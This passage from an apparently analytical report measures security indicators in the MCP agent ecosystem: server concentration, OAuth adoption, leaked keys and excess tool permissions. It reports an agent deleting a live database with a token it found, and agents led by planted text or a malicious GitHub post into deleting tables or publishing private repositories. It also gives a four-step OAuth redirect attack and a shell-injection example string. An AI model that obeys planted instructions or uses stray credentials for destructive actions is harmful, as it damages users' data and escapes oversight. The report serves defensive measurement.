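Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 remote servers, 150 from Smithery and 29 from the official registry. Only 76 were reachable, and 65 of those were on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web. Sohail measured the concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the providers' shares:

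$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2 = 0.736$$

An index of 1 would mean that one provider had every server, and the study treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

The sample exaggerates the concentration, because 56 of the 76 servers came from Smithery, which puts all of them behind a single domain. If that whole domain is on Cloudflare, as seems likely, then Cloudflare has 9 of the 20 servers from the official registry. Three other networks have three each and two have one each. The index for those 20 is 0.275, barely above the threshold. Cloudflare also often passes traffic on to machines elsewhere, so the servers themselves may be more spread out than their addresses suggest. (The date of the data is unclear too. Sohail gives June 2025, three months before the official registry opened.)

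In OX Security's larger sample, 15.6% of hostnames led to machines outside the United States, according to The Hacker News. Another 0.45%, or about 23, used consumer services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet, so some public MCP servers probably run in people's homes.

Heavy concentration means that one outage or break-in could affect many agents at once, but also that one company can protect many servers with a single decision. Smithery requires a login for the servers it hosts. Sohail could not see the tools on any of those 56 servers without logging in, but could on 7 of the 20 others. Careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery, so the login requirement may not explain the whole difference.

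### What adoption predicts

The main reason to use adoption as an indicator is that the more tasks agents carry out, the more chances they have to make a mistake or meet an attacker. Monthly downloads rose nearly eightfold in the year to November 2026. Even if real use only quadrupled, incidents per task would have had to fall by three quarters to keep the number of incidents level. Popularity also attracts attackers. Because so many downloads go to ten listings, an attacker who slipped malicious code into one of those packages could reach a very large number of machines.

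Harm per task may well fall as a technology spreads. Hosting platforms can add logins by default, and businesses that adopt MCP later may be stricter about security than the early hobbyists. A census that weights every server equally would miss much of this. On PostHog's busy server, 84% of sign-ins use OAuth, while only 30% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found support it. One company's server can't represent the rest, but the gap shows how much the results could change if researchers weighted servers by use.

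Much of the growth in listings may also come from servers that nobody uses. When Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled the servers that required no login, most were tests or demonstrations. If the tens of thousands of new entries in the official registry are similar, they are of little help in predicting the number of incidents.

Unused servers can still do harm. One server in that selection was an internal customer database that its owner had left open by mistake, so anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. OX Security found six listed servers on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server.

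The right measure of adoption depends on the kind of incident. For accidents like the one at PocketOS, the right measure is the number of tasks that agents carry out, or the number of tool calls if task counts are unavailable. For break-ins through exposed servers, it is the number of reachable servers with valuable data or powerful tools, no matter how little people use them. For malicious packages, the number of installs matters most.

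Showing that adoption leads incidents is harder because both have been rising. A forecaster would learn more by comparing products that grew at different speeds. For example, ChatGPT's MCP calls more than doubled in August 2026. If calls from another agent product stayed level that month, the forecaster could check whether incidents involving ChatGPT rose faster than those involving the other product over the following months.

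## Credentials: static keys, delegated access and leaked secrets

The agent at PocketOS could delete a live database because it found a working long-lived token in a file. Keys like that are common in agent software. Outsiders can look for them by checking what kind of login servers require and by searching public code for keys that developers published by mistake. Both counts are easy to misread. For example, estimates of the share of MCP servers that use OAuth range from about 8% to 30%, mostly because researchers chose their servers differently and looked at different credentials.

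### How a key in a file becomes an incident

Suppose a developer wants an agent to query a company database. The setup guide for the MCP server shows a settings file with a user name and password written into the database's address, so the developer copies the example and fills in the real ones. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes popular guides that teach this for Postgres, a database, and Figma, a design tool. (GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked keys, so alarming numbers are good for its business.)

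Copies of the key can then spread if the developer publishes the project on GitHub with the settings file still in it, or if backup software uploads the file to the cloud. Agent software makes more copies. Trail of Bits found that the code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved whole conversations, including any keys users had typed in, to log files that anyone with an account on the machine could read.

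Someone may eventually find a copy of the key. Anyone can scan public GitHub for strings that look like keys, and malware can search private machines. In 2025, attackers slipped malicious code into versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that the code collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines and used AI tools already installed on those machines to help with the search.

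Someone who steals a static key can use it from any computer until someone revokes it. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that first appeared in 2025, used stolen publishing tokens to add itself to software packages its victims maintained.

OAuth reduces the risk at each of these points. The settings file never contains a password, because the developer approves access in a browser. The client's token could still end up in a log or a backup, but access tokens usually expire within hours, so a copy found a month later would usually no longer work. If the token is read-only, a thief who uses it before it expires could read the database but not delete it. The owner can also revoke one program's token without disrupting the others. By contrast, GitGuardian observes that companies often leave a leaked static key in place because too many systems depend on it.

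This protection has gaps. Ganesan points out that by default an OAuth token also works for whoever holds it, although an extension called DPoP can tie a token to a secret that stays with the client. Agents that work for a long time need new tokens without asking the user to authorize access again. They can hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who copies a poorly protected refresh token has something close to a static key. The July 2026 version of MCP explains how clients can request refresh tokens, and Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, thinks agents may make such long-running access more common.

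OAuth also offers little protection when an attacker steers the agent that legitimately holds the token. In one 2025 case in Ganesan's collection, a malicious post on a public GitHub project led an agent to read private projects and publish their contents, without anyone stealing a key. The agent's token covered every project the user could reach, so limiting it to fewer projects would have reduced the damage, but shortening its lifetime would not have.

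### Three studies, three OAuth rates

The most widely repeated figure comes from Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a survey by the security company Astrix. It is the lowest but one of three that seem to measure the same thing:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Share with OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | README files of about 5,200 public GitHub repositories | 8.5% |
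| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 live remote servers that answered without a login | 8.2% |

OAuth use almost certainly did not more than triple in seven months and then collapse in the next two, although the figures in the table follow that pattern when read in order of date.

Skverer's survey searched GitHub for MCP projects, favouring those with the most stars, and used a language model to classify each server's credentials from the project's README (its introductory page), without contacting any servers. It found that 88% of servers needed credentials. About 53% used static keys, 8.5% used OAuth, and for 26.4% the method was unclear. Some or all of the unclear cases could be OAuth, so even if the model's other classifications are right, the OAuth rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to about 35%.

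The sample size is also uncertain, and the percentages probably describe somewhat fewer servers than the headline figure. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to be real MCP servers, and Skverer puts the sample at roughly 19% of an estimated 20,000 servers, which would be about 3,800.

A README also tends to describe the key a server needs to access the service behind it, while a scan detects whether clients must log in to the server itself. The same server can require OAuth from its clients and use a static key to access that service.

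Many projects in the survey are also local servers. Under the Model Context Protocol, local servers should not follow the standard's OAuth procedure and should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning values the host passes to the program when it starts. Skverer reports that 79% of API keys reach servers this way and treats this as a weakness. The servers are doing what the standard recommends, but the practice is a weakness if the host keeps the values in an unprotected file.

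Later citations of the number left out these details. API Evangelist's *Week of June 21* (2026) took the 8.5% from the headline of a Microsoft article and presented it as the share of "deployed" servers with OAuth. By then the figure was eight months old, and Zhou and colleagues had found more than three times that share among running servers.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) asked for no login, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used a static token or key. About half of the servers with a login therefore used OAuth. The version of the Model Context Protocol standard then in force made authorization optional and recommended OAuth for remote servers that had it. The standard therefore allowed servers to have no login, but using static keys went against its recommendation.

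This is the best of the three estimates for remote servers, but its coverage is incomplete. The search engines that Zhou and colleagues used can miss servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks, which sit between a website and its visitors. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026. If both teams counted the same way, Zhou and colleagues reached a little under two thirds of them.

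Padilla's 8.2% OAuth figure is low largely because the study left out servers that refused to connect without a login, as servers with OAuth normally do. The 34 OAuth servers that remained presumably accepted connections without a login and required one later. The size of this effect is plausible, since a scan of Zhou and colleagues' servers that missed four in five of those with OAuth and kept all the others would report an OAuth rate of 8%.

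The other 380 servers, 91.8% of the total, lacked OAuth. That doesn't mean they were open to everyone, because many asked for a static token or key. In the one run where Padilla counted servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential, there were 106 out of 464, or 23%. Padilla's own discussion blurs the distinction and describes the 91.8% as the rate of "unauthenticated" servers. (Some of the keys gave little protection, since Padilla often found tokens that were predictable or even empty.)

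It is unclear why Padilla's share of open servers, 23%, is well below the 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues. Padilla left out servers that refuse unauthenticated connections, which should have raised the share. Perhaps the two studies defined "open" differently. A server can show its list of tools to anyone but require a key to call one, and a study that checks the list would count that server as open. Padilla also writes that the tests covered only servers with no authentication requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the 23%.

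A fourth source gives a figure closer to that of Zhou and colleagues. Bloomberry (2026) tracked 1,412 servers that companies run for outside users and found that 38.7% required no login in February 2026. The two lists of servers come from different places, so the similar results make both estimates slightly more credible. Bloomberry's result also suggests that companies leave servers open as well as hobbyists, though some companies may do so on purpose, for example to let agents search their public documentation.

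### When one host changes a default

Even a well-defined login rate can change for reasons unrelated to how careful developers are. For example, the hosting platform Smithery requires a login whatever a server's developer does, so Sohail found no open servers there, compared with 35% elsewhere.

Across all 76 servers in that study, 9% were open. If Smithery dropped its requirement, the 53 of its servers that had turned Sohail away could all open at once, raising the rate to 79%. More plausibly, a host that now leaves servers open could start requiring logins, and the rate would fall sharply. The servers would be safer, but the drop would happen only once, and a forecaster who extrapolated from it would expect further improvement the next quarter even though nobody was working on it. Reporting the rate separately for each large host would make such sudden changes easy to recognise.

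A shared login also creates a single point of failure. GitGuardian's researchers found that a flaw in how Smithery built its customers' servers exposed a token. Anyone with the token could run code on all of the more than 3,000 servers Smithery hosted and reach the keys of thousands of customers. A survey of logins would have missed this flaw and given the platform a perfect score.

### OAuth with flaws

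Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers implement OAuth. All 119 servers that they could test had at least one flaw, and the total was 325. (Their counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

The commonest flaw was in client registration. Before a user can log in, the login service has to know which program is asking and where to send the user's approval. Many MCP servers let any program register itself automatically, because users arrive with a great variety of clients. On 114 of the 119 servers, a program could register any return address it liked, which makes the following attack possible:

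1. The attacker registers a client whose return address is the attacker's own website.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the genuine login page, with that client's details in it.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The login service sends an approval code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for a token to the victim's account.

The victim has to click the link and approve, and a careful person might notice an odd return address. But 72 of the servers did not properly show the address on the approval page, and 81 let clients skip or weaken PKCE, which checks that the program collecting the token is the one that started the login. These groups overlap. The researchers did not take over other people's accounts, to avoid harming real users, and they don't report any attacks by criminals.

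The result does not extend to every server with OAuth. Of the 2,428 in the sample, the researchers considered only the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed to connect, 316 that companies had restricted to their own users, and some others. The remaining 119 all had the feature behind the most common flaw and were probably less protected than average. Another 32 of the 1,118 advertised OAuth but needed no login, so a scan that relies on what servers advertise will overstate protection.

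The share of servers with at least one flaw would also make a poor indicator because it hardly varies. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. A measure that starts near 100% everywhere has little room to rise, and it would fall only if a server fixed all its flaws.

The share of servers that accept any return address would tell a forecaster more. It may already be falling, since the July 2026 version of MCP deprecated automatic registration in favour of a method that ties a client's identity to a document at a fixed web address, as *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* explains. Servers can keep using the old method for now, and upgrades tend to be slow. In April 2026, 89.4% of the services that Censys found used the March 2025 version of the protocol, although two newer ones were out. (A server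 usually replies in the version the client requests, so Censys's own settings may account for part of this.)

### Keys in public code

GitGuardian scans public GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) for leaked secrets such as keys. In 2025 it found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked at the time.

Some of the other 91% still pose a risk. Some had presumably expired, but many kinds of key have no automatic check. GitGuardian calculates that prioritising only keys it can confirm would miss 46% of critical secrets. However, it rates about 10% of working keys as low-impact, for instance because they open only a test system.

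GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a web summary of the same research, lists the most common working keys in MCP files. Google keys made up 19.2%, and keys for three services that search or read the web (Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search) together made up 34.1%. A thief could use the keys for those three services mainly to run up bills. Postgres database addresses made up 14%, or about 300, and could do far more harm because they often include the password. A total that counts search keys and database addresses equally could double without much change in danger if most of the increase came from search keys.

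The monthly number of secrets in MCP files peaked in August 2025 and stayed high for the rest of the year, while MCP kept growing. Bloomberry's count of company-run servers, for example, more than tripled between August 2025 and February 2026. Leaks per server therefore probably fell, perhaps because better guides appeared or GitHub blocked more keys before developers could publish them. GitGuardian doesn't test these explanations.

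For one coding agent, it does publish a rate. Commits that named Claude Code as co-author contained 31 secrets per 1,000 in August 2025, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December they contained 13 per 1,000, about the same as human commits. The number of commits had grown so much that December's 2.16 million would still have contained about 28,000 secrets. (GitGuardian also gives a rate of 3.2% for the whole year, or 32 per 1,000. That can't be the average of months that never exceeded 31.)

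Leaked keys often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Of the keys that had worked in 2025, 77% still worked. These figures cover all kinds of secrets on public GitHub, with no separate figure for MCP files.

The number of new leaks can therefore fall while the number of usable keys rises. If MCP keys last as long as others, about 1,630 of the 2,117 still worked at the start of 2026. Suppose that only half as many leak in 2026, or 1,058, that 77% of these survive to the end of the year, and that 9% of the older ones stop working, in line with the decline among the 2022 keys. The total is then

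$$0.91 \times 1{,}630 + 0.77 \times 1{,}058 \approx 2{,}300$$

The number of leaked keys that still work rose 41% over a year in which new leaks halved. An attacker can use an old key as easily as a new one, so this total matters more for future incidents than the number of new leaks.

GitGuardian's figures are more comparable over time than most in this field, because it reran its improved false-alarm filter on data back to 2021. But it also added 105 detectors for specific kinds of key in 2025, many of them for AI services. So some of the reported 81% rise in leaked AI keys may come from recognising keys it had previously classed as generic.

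Public GitHub also shows only a small part of the problem. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of public repositories and in 32.2% of its customers' internal ones. Data on secrets stored on individual machines is rare, but GitGuardian was able to study some because the attackers behind a later wave of Shai-Hulud published what they had stolen. The data covered 6,943 machines and 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so an agent or a thief has many chances to come across it. More than half of the machines were automated systems that build and test software.

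### Keys in agent skills

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what share of agent skills leak credentials. Skills are packages of written instructions and small programs that teach an agent a task. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, they randomly sampled a tenth of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, ran suspicious skills with fake keys in a closed environment, and reviewed the results by hand.

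Of the 17,022 skills, 520 (3.1%) exposed credentials, and 83 of those were malicious. The most common mistake was printing a key in a debugging message. In ordinary software only a developer would see the message, but an agent adds a program's output to the model's context, where an attacker could plant an instruction to pass the key on.

Another 107 skills, or 0.63%, had a real credential written into their files. Because the sample is large and random, the sampling error is only about 0.1 percentage points either way. A repeat of the study that found 0.9% would very likely reflect a real increase, at least in that marketplace.

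After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. But keys removed from the original projects remained in more than 50 copies made by other people. Deleting a key from a file does not disable it, so a repeat study that looked only at the marketplace could record an improvement while the keys still gave access to the same accounts.

### Which count to repeat

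The share of servers using OAuth is a poor leading indicator. It depends heavily on how researchers find servers, and it covers only how clients gain access to a server, so it would have missed the loose token at PocketOS. For break-ins through exposed servers, a better measure is the share of servers that let a stranger call a tool without any credential. This is more directly linked to harm because an attacker needs only the server's address. Researchers would have to check the same servers each time and report results for each host.

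For agent-driven incidents, the best credential measure that outsiders could repeat is probably the number of working keys per thousand public agent configuration files. Somebody gave each of these keys to an agent, so the count reflects how people equip their agents even if no thief ever finds the keys. It also includes local servers, which scans can't reach. Testing whether a key still works takes much less judgement than interpreting a README. Dividing by the number of files would separate careless habits from the growth of MCP. GitGuardian reports the number of secrets in these files but not the number of files, so it would need to publish the file count and the results of regular retests of older keys.

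This measure has a version of the Smithery problem. GitHub blocks some recognisable keys before they become public. If it blocked more kinds, the count would drop even if the same keys stayed in files on developers' machines. Outsiders would also struggle to check the results, since testing other people's keys may be illegal.

The count of leaked secrets is also only loosely linked to harm by agents. Somebody who finds a database password on GitHub can log in and steal data without involving an agent, so the count may predict ordinary credential theft better than agent-driven incidents. Nobody seems to have tested whether it predicts either. GitGuardian's monthly figures for 2025 and the dated records in the Agent Incident Registry would allow a first comparison, but with fewer than two harmful agent incidents a month, one year of data could reveal only a very strong relationship.

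## Tool permissions and what agents are able to do

How much harm a misused credential can do depends on what it permits. The token at PocketOS, for example, could do far more than the company had intended. Researchers have found a lot of this excess power in MCP servers and agent skills. It is less clear whether more power leads to more incidents, because much of it goes unused and some people give agents the most freedom where mistakes would do the least harm.

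### Four meanings of permission

Suppose a manager asks an agent for last month's sales total, and the agent looks it up through an MCP server connected to the company database. Four different quantities could describe the agent's power:

| Quantity | In the example | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool could do | Run any database command, including deletion | Often, from public code or a remote server's list of tools |
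| What the credential permits | Everything, because the server logs in as an administrator | Rarely, though setup instructions show what developers recommend |
| What the agent did | Read one table | No, only the companies that run the agent, model or server can |
| What the task needed | Permission to read one table | No, because it depends on the user's request |

Outsiders have the best view of what tools could do. For example, Padilla found 687 tools on internet-facing servers that had no access control and could run shell commands, which can control a whole computer. A few servers with many tools each could account for much of this count. A server can also offer much more than its users want. GitHub's official MCP server had over 90 tools, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and most hosts gave users no easy way to limit an agent to the safe ones.

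Database credentials often permit far more than the tools use. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. It sorted both the permissions in each server's setup instructions and the commands in its code into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administration, which includes deleting whole tables. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher level than the code used. Forty-seven called for full control of the database, although 31 of those only read and added records.

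The 81.5% may overstate the excess. Some servers pass on whatever command the model writes, and those commands don't appear in the code, so a server that users rely on to delete data can look as if it only reads it. The figure also reflects the permissions developers recommend. A careful company can ignore those instructions and create a read-only account, and outsiders wouldn't know.

Excess permissions matter because a database checks only the agent's credential before running a command. In a demonstration by Ma and colleagues, planted text led a reporting agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command because the agent's credential allowed it.

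Agent skills show a gap between what software could do and what it does. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. It used a language model to assess what each skill could do from its files, then had an agent run nearly all of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm. By that assessment, half of the skills could run shell commands, but shell commands appeared in only 518 runs (8%). One short session exercises few of a skill's functions, so the true share could be higher. But the agent also used the shell in every control run, so the skills may not have caused the commands.

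Skill authors can declare which tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable settings (12.7%) declared any. Of those, 59% left out some of what the skill could do. The declaration lists tools that the agent may use without asking. It doesn't limit the skill to those tools, and in at least one major agent all the others remain available. An increase in declarations could mean better documentation or fewer permission prompts.

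Measuring what a task needed is harder, because someone has to specify the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used software to generate plausible requests for each skill, then remove suspicious actions and check whether the skill still did its job. An action counted as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or the job succeeded without it. One skill was supposed to chart the user's work sessions but also sent the report and details of the user's computer to an outside Telegram account.

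The method found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. This is far below the 81.5% for database servers, partly because the method counts actions that skills take, while Ma and colleagues counted permissions that an agent may never use. Real users' requests may also differ from the generated ones.

Even a fully specified task may have no single smallest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analysed the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. About a third of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which connects programs to Microsoft's cloud services, had several minimal permissions, each allowing something the others did not. On Google's services, 3.2% of tasks did. Any measure of excess permission therefore needs a fixed rule for choosing between the alternatives, or two careful researchers could score the same agent differently.

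### What 177,436 public tools can do

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compiled the largest dataset of agent tools at the time. It combines servers from the registry Smithery with GitHub projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star. Stein used a language model to filter 73,338 candidates down to the 19,388 that were real MCP servers with clearly described tools. These servers had 177,436 tools in total.

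The model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools, such as web search, read data. Reasoning tools process information, for example by running a calculation. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a calendar or a bank balance. Human reviewers agreed with 81% of the labels.

To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from two public package registries:

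| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools for specific software, such as a calendar or a social network, drove the early growth. Later growth came mainly from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose more steeply, from 21% to 71%.

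Stein also separated narrow servers, which connect to one service or data source, from general-purpose ones, which let an agent browse any website or run any code. General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved action tools. (This label is less reliable. Reviewers agreed with it 72% of the time, which is only fair agreement after allowing for chance.)

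The share of action tools rose in these data, but the rise is a weaker warning than it looks. The starting figure is based on very few downloads. Even in January 2025 there were only about 80,000 a month, compared with 14 million in February 2026. Most of the rise also came early. The average for the whole period, weighted by downloads, is almost the same as the final figure, so the share must already have been around 65% when most of the downloads took place. Because the share has levelled off, it can't give much warning of further growth in risk.

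The method also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a file server has two perception tools, a browser server has two perception tools and 18 action tools, and developers download each server 1,000 times. The method would count 18,000 of the 22,000 uses (82%) as actions, even if agents only used the browser to read pages.

The trend shows developers moving from some servers to others. It can't show whether individual servers became more powerful, because for every server created before October 2025, Stein used the tools it had on 1 October 2025, even when counting downloads from 2024.

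To judge the stakes, the model matched each tool to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET scores each occupation from 0 to 100, based on workers' answers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Stein treated scores from 50 to 75 as medium stakes and anything higher as high. Most action tools were medium stakes and supported tasks such as editing files. Finance was the main exception, with more high-stakes action tools than expected from the overall pattern.

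These scores rate the occupation a tool supports rather than the action it takes. Deleting a live database is a job for a systems administrator, which Stein gives as an example of a medium-stakes occupation. A tool that processes medical images counts as high-stakes because of the profession it supports. Scoring whether anyone can undo an action would be more useful for predicting harm.

Public tools may also become less informative. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of being written with AI help, up from 6% in January 2025. Stein expects this kind of monitoring to stop being useful if agents start writing their own tools as needed, since many of those tools would never be public.

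### Early warning and payment tools

Stein gives two examples of early warning. A calendar server appeared months before Anthropic and OpenAI added the same connection. A tool for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and became official in April, before the company announced a wallet for agents on its website in the middle of the year.

Both examples are tools that turned out to matter. A fair test would start with every kind of tool that was public in, say, December 2024 and count how many the major products later added. If there were 1,000 kinds and the products added 20, a new kind of tool would have only a 2% chance of being added, even if all 20 had appeared on GitHub first. The test would also have to count the connections that products added without an earlier public version.

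The AI Security Institute and the Bank of England also collaborated on a trial with UK financial authorities that included Stein's monitoring. A language model rated how much each server could do with payments, from 0 to 4. A server scored 1 if it only displayed past payments, 2 if it created a payment link, 3 if it paid through a company such as PayPal, and 4 if it could send cryptocurrency directly. The number of public servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments.

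That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period. A regulator who saw only the payment figures could have mistaken this general growth for a sudden shift into finance.

The count can still help the authorities decide which firms to interview and whose usage data to request, as Stein recommends. The study didn't measure fraud or losses, so it can't show that the count predicts either. Whether a payment tool causes losses depends partly on spending limits and on whether a person confirms each payment.

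### How often agents act without approval

Approval settings determine whether a person sees an agent's action before it happens. Companies that make agents can measure this directly, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Presumably some had switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stopping it when something looked wrong.

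An average across all users could be misleading because it depends on the mix of new and experienced users. With rates of 20% for new users and 40% for experienced users, the average is 30% when each group accounts for half of the sessions. If new users then grow to three quarters of sessions, the average drops to 25% although nobody has become more careful. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so the effect could be large.

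By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are broader than they look. For instance, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program in practice lets it run almost anything.

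When Claude Code did ask, users approved 97% of the requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which suggests that many people are careless, although the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. A count of agents with an approval step would therefore greatly overstate how well people supervise them.

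Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The company has an interest in the result, and people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

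Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans for individuals and teams on 14 August 2026. The share of sessions without a person approving each action has probably jumped since then. If Anthropic's results hold up, risk per session fell at the same time, so a forecaster who took the jump as a sign of rising risk per session would have been wrong.

Surveys cover more products but rely on what people report about themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. About a fifth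 said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Neither survey used a random sample, so a later survey could get different results because it reached different people.

The survey of 203 developers also supports the idea that risky conditions occur together. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

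### From permission to harm

Downloads are a poor guide to which capabilities agents use. Servers for software and IT work received 90% of downloads in Stein's data, but software engineering accounted for about half of a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. The two sources define the category differently and cover different users, but the gap is large enough that downloads could easily miss growth in other kinds of work.

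Many action tools have effects that are easy to reverse. In the same sample, a language model classified only 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible. A rise in that share would be more worrying than a rise in file edits, which developers can often undo from a saved copy. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the calls, though the experiment with paid testers suggests that this is weak protection.

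Sandboxes further complicate the link between permissions and risk. An agent that can delete everything in a disposable copy of a database may be safer than one with a slightly excessive permission on the live version. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that sandboxes and lists of allowed commands already cover many of its agents' commands, leaving few that need automated review. Outsiders who count broad permissions can't tell which ones apply inside a sandbox.

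Counting action tools can also underestimate risk, because tools that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read private information, take in text that the attacker controls, and send data out. Pandey and colleagues found that 628 of their 6,309 skills (10%) had all three abilities. An agent can also get these abilities from three separate servers, each of which would pass inspection.

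### An indicator from setup instructions

Outsiders could track how many installations come with instructions that ask for more destructive power than the tools use. The indicator would combine the method of Ma and colleagues with download counts. For each server *i* in a fixed group, let *d* be its monthly installations. Let *e* be 1 if the instructions ask for administrator rights that the tools don't use, and 0 otherwise. The indicator is

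$$E = \frac{\sum_i d_i e_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

Here is an invented group of five database servers:

| Server | Monthly installations | Most powerful thing its tools do | Permission the instructions ask for | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales reports | 40,000 | Read | Administer | 1 |
| Support tickets | 30,000 | Change | Change | 0 |
| Test data | 15,000 | Delete tables | Administer | 0 |
| Customer lookup | 10,000 | Read | Read | 0 |
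| Staff rota | 5,000 | Change | Administer | 1 |

The sales and rota servers request administrator rights they don't use and account for 45,000 of the 100,000 installations, so *E* is 45%. The share of installations with a server that can change or delete data is 50%. If the sales server's developer rewrites the instructions to recommend a read-only account, *E* falls to 5% while the other measure stays at 50%. *E* therefore tracks a problem that developers can fix without making their tools less useful.

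*E* can also change without anyone rewriting instructions. If installations of the sales server double, *E* rises to 85,000 out of 140,000, or 61%. Statisticians handle the same problem in price indexes by holding the basket of goods fixed. Researchers could report two versions of *E*. One would hold each server's share of installations at its January level, to isolate changes in permissions. The other would use current installations, to show how many people the excess affects.

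Servers that pass on any command the model writes need a separate count. Their tools can use every right that the instructions request, so *e* would be 0 even though these servers may be the most dangerous in the group. *E* also doesn't account for sandboxes or users who ignore the instructions.

If *E* predicts anything, it is more likely to predict the severity of incidents than their number. Excess rights don't make an agent err more often, but they make some errors much more harmful. Researchers could check whether a rise in *E* precedes a rise in the share of database incidents that end in deletion. Using a share would remove much of the effect of growing use, though deletions may still attract more press coverage than smaller errors.

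*E* would not have covered the incident at PocketOS, where the agent used a cloud host's interface directly. A similar check for cloud hosts would be to create an ordinary token for a narrow job, such as managing web domains, and test whether it can also delete stored data. Judging by the events at PocketOS, Railway would have failed that test in April 2026.

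## Flaws in tool code and tools that change without notice

Broad permissions are more dangerous when a flaw in a tool's code lets an attacker misuse them. Suppose a tool converts images by pasting a file name into a system command. If the code doesn't check the name, an attacker who gets an agent to pass on `photo.png; rm -r data` can delete the `data` folder. Researchers scan published MCP servers for flaws like this, and the share they flag ranges from about 3% to 33%, though much of that spread probably comes from differences between the scanners.

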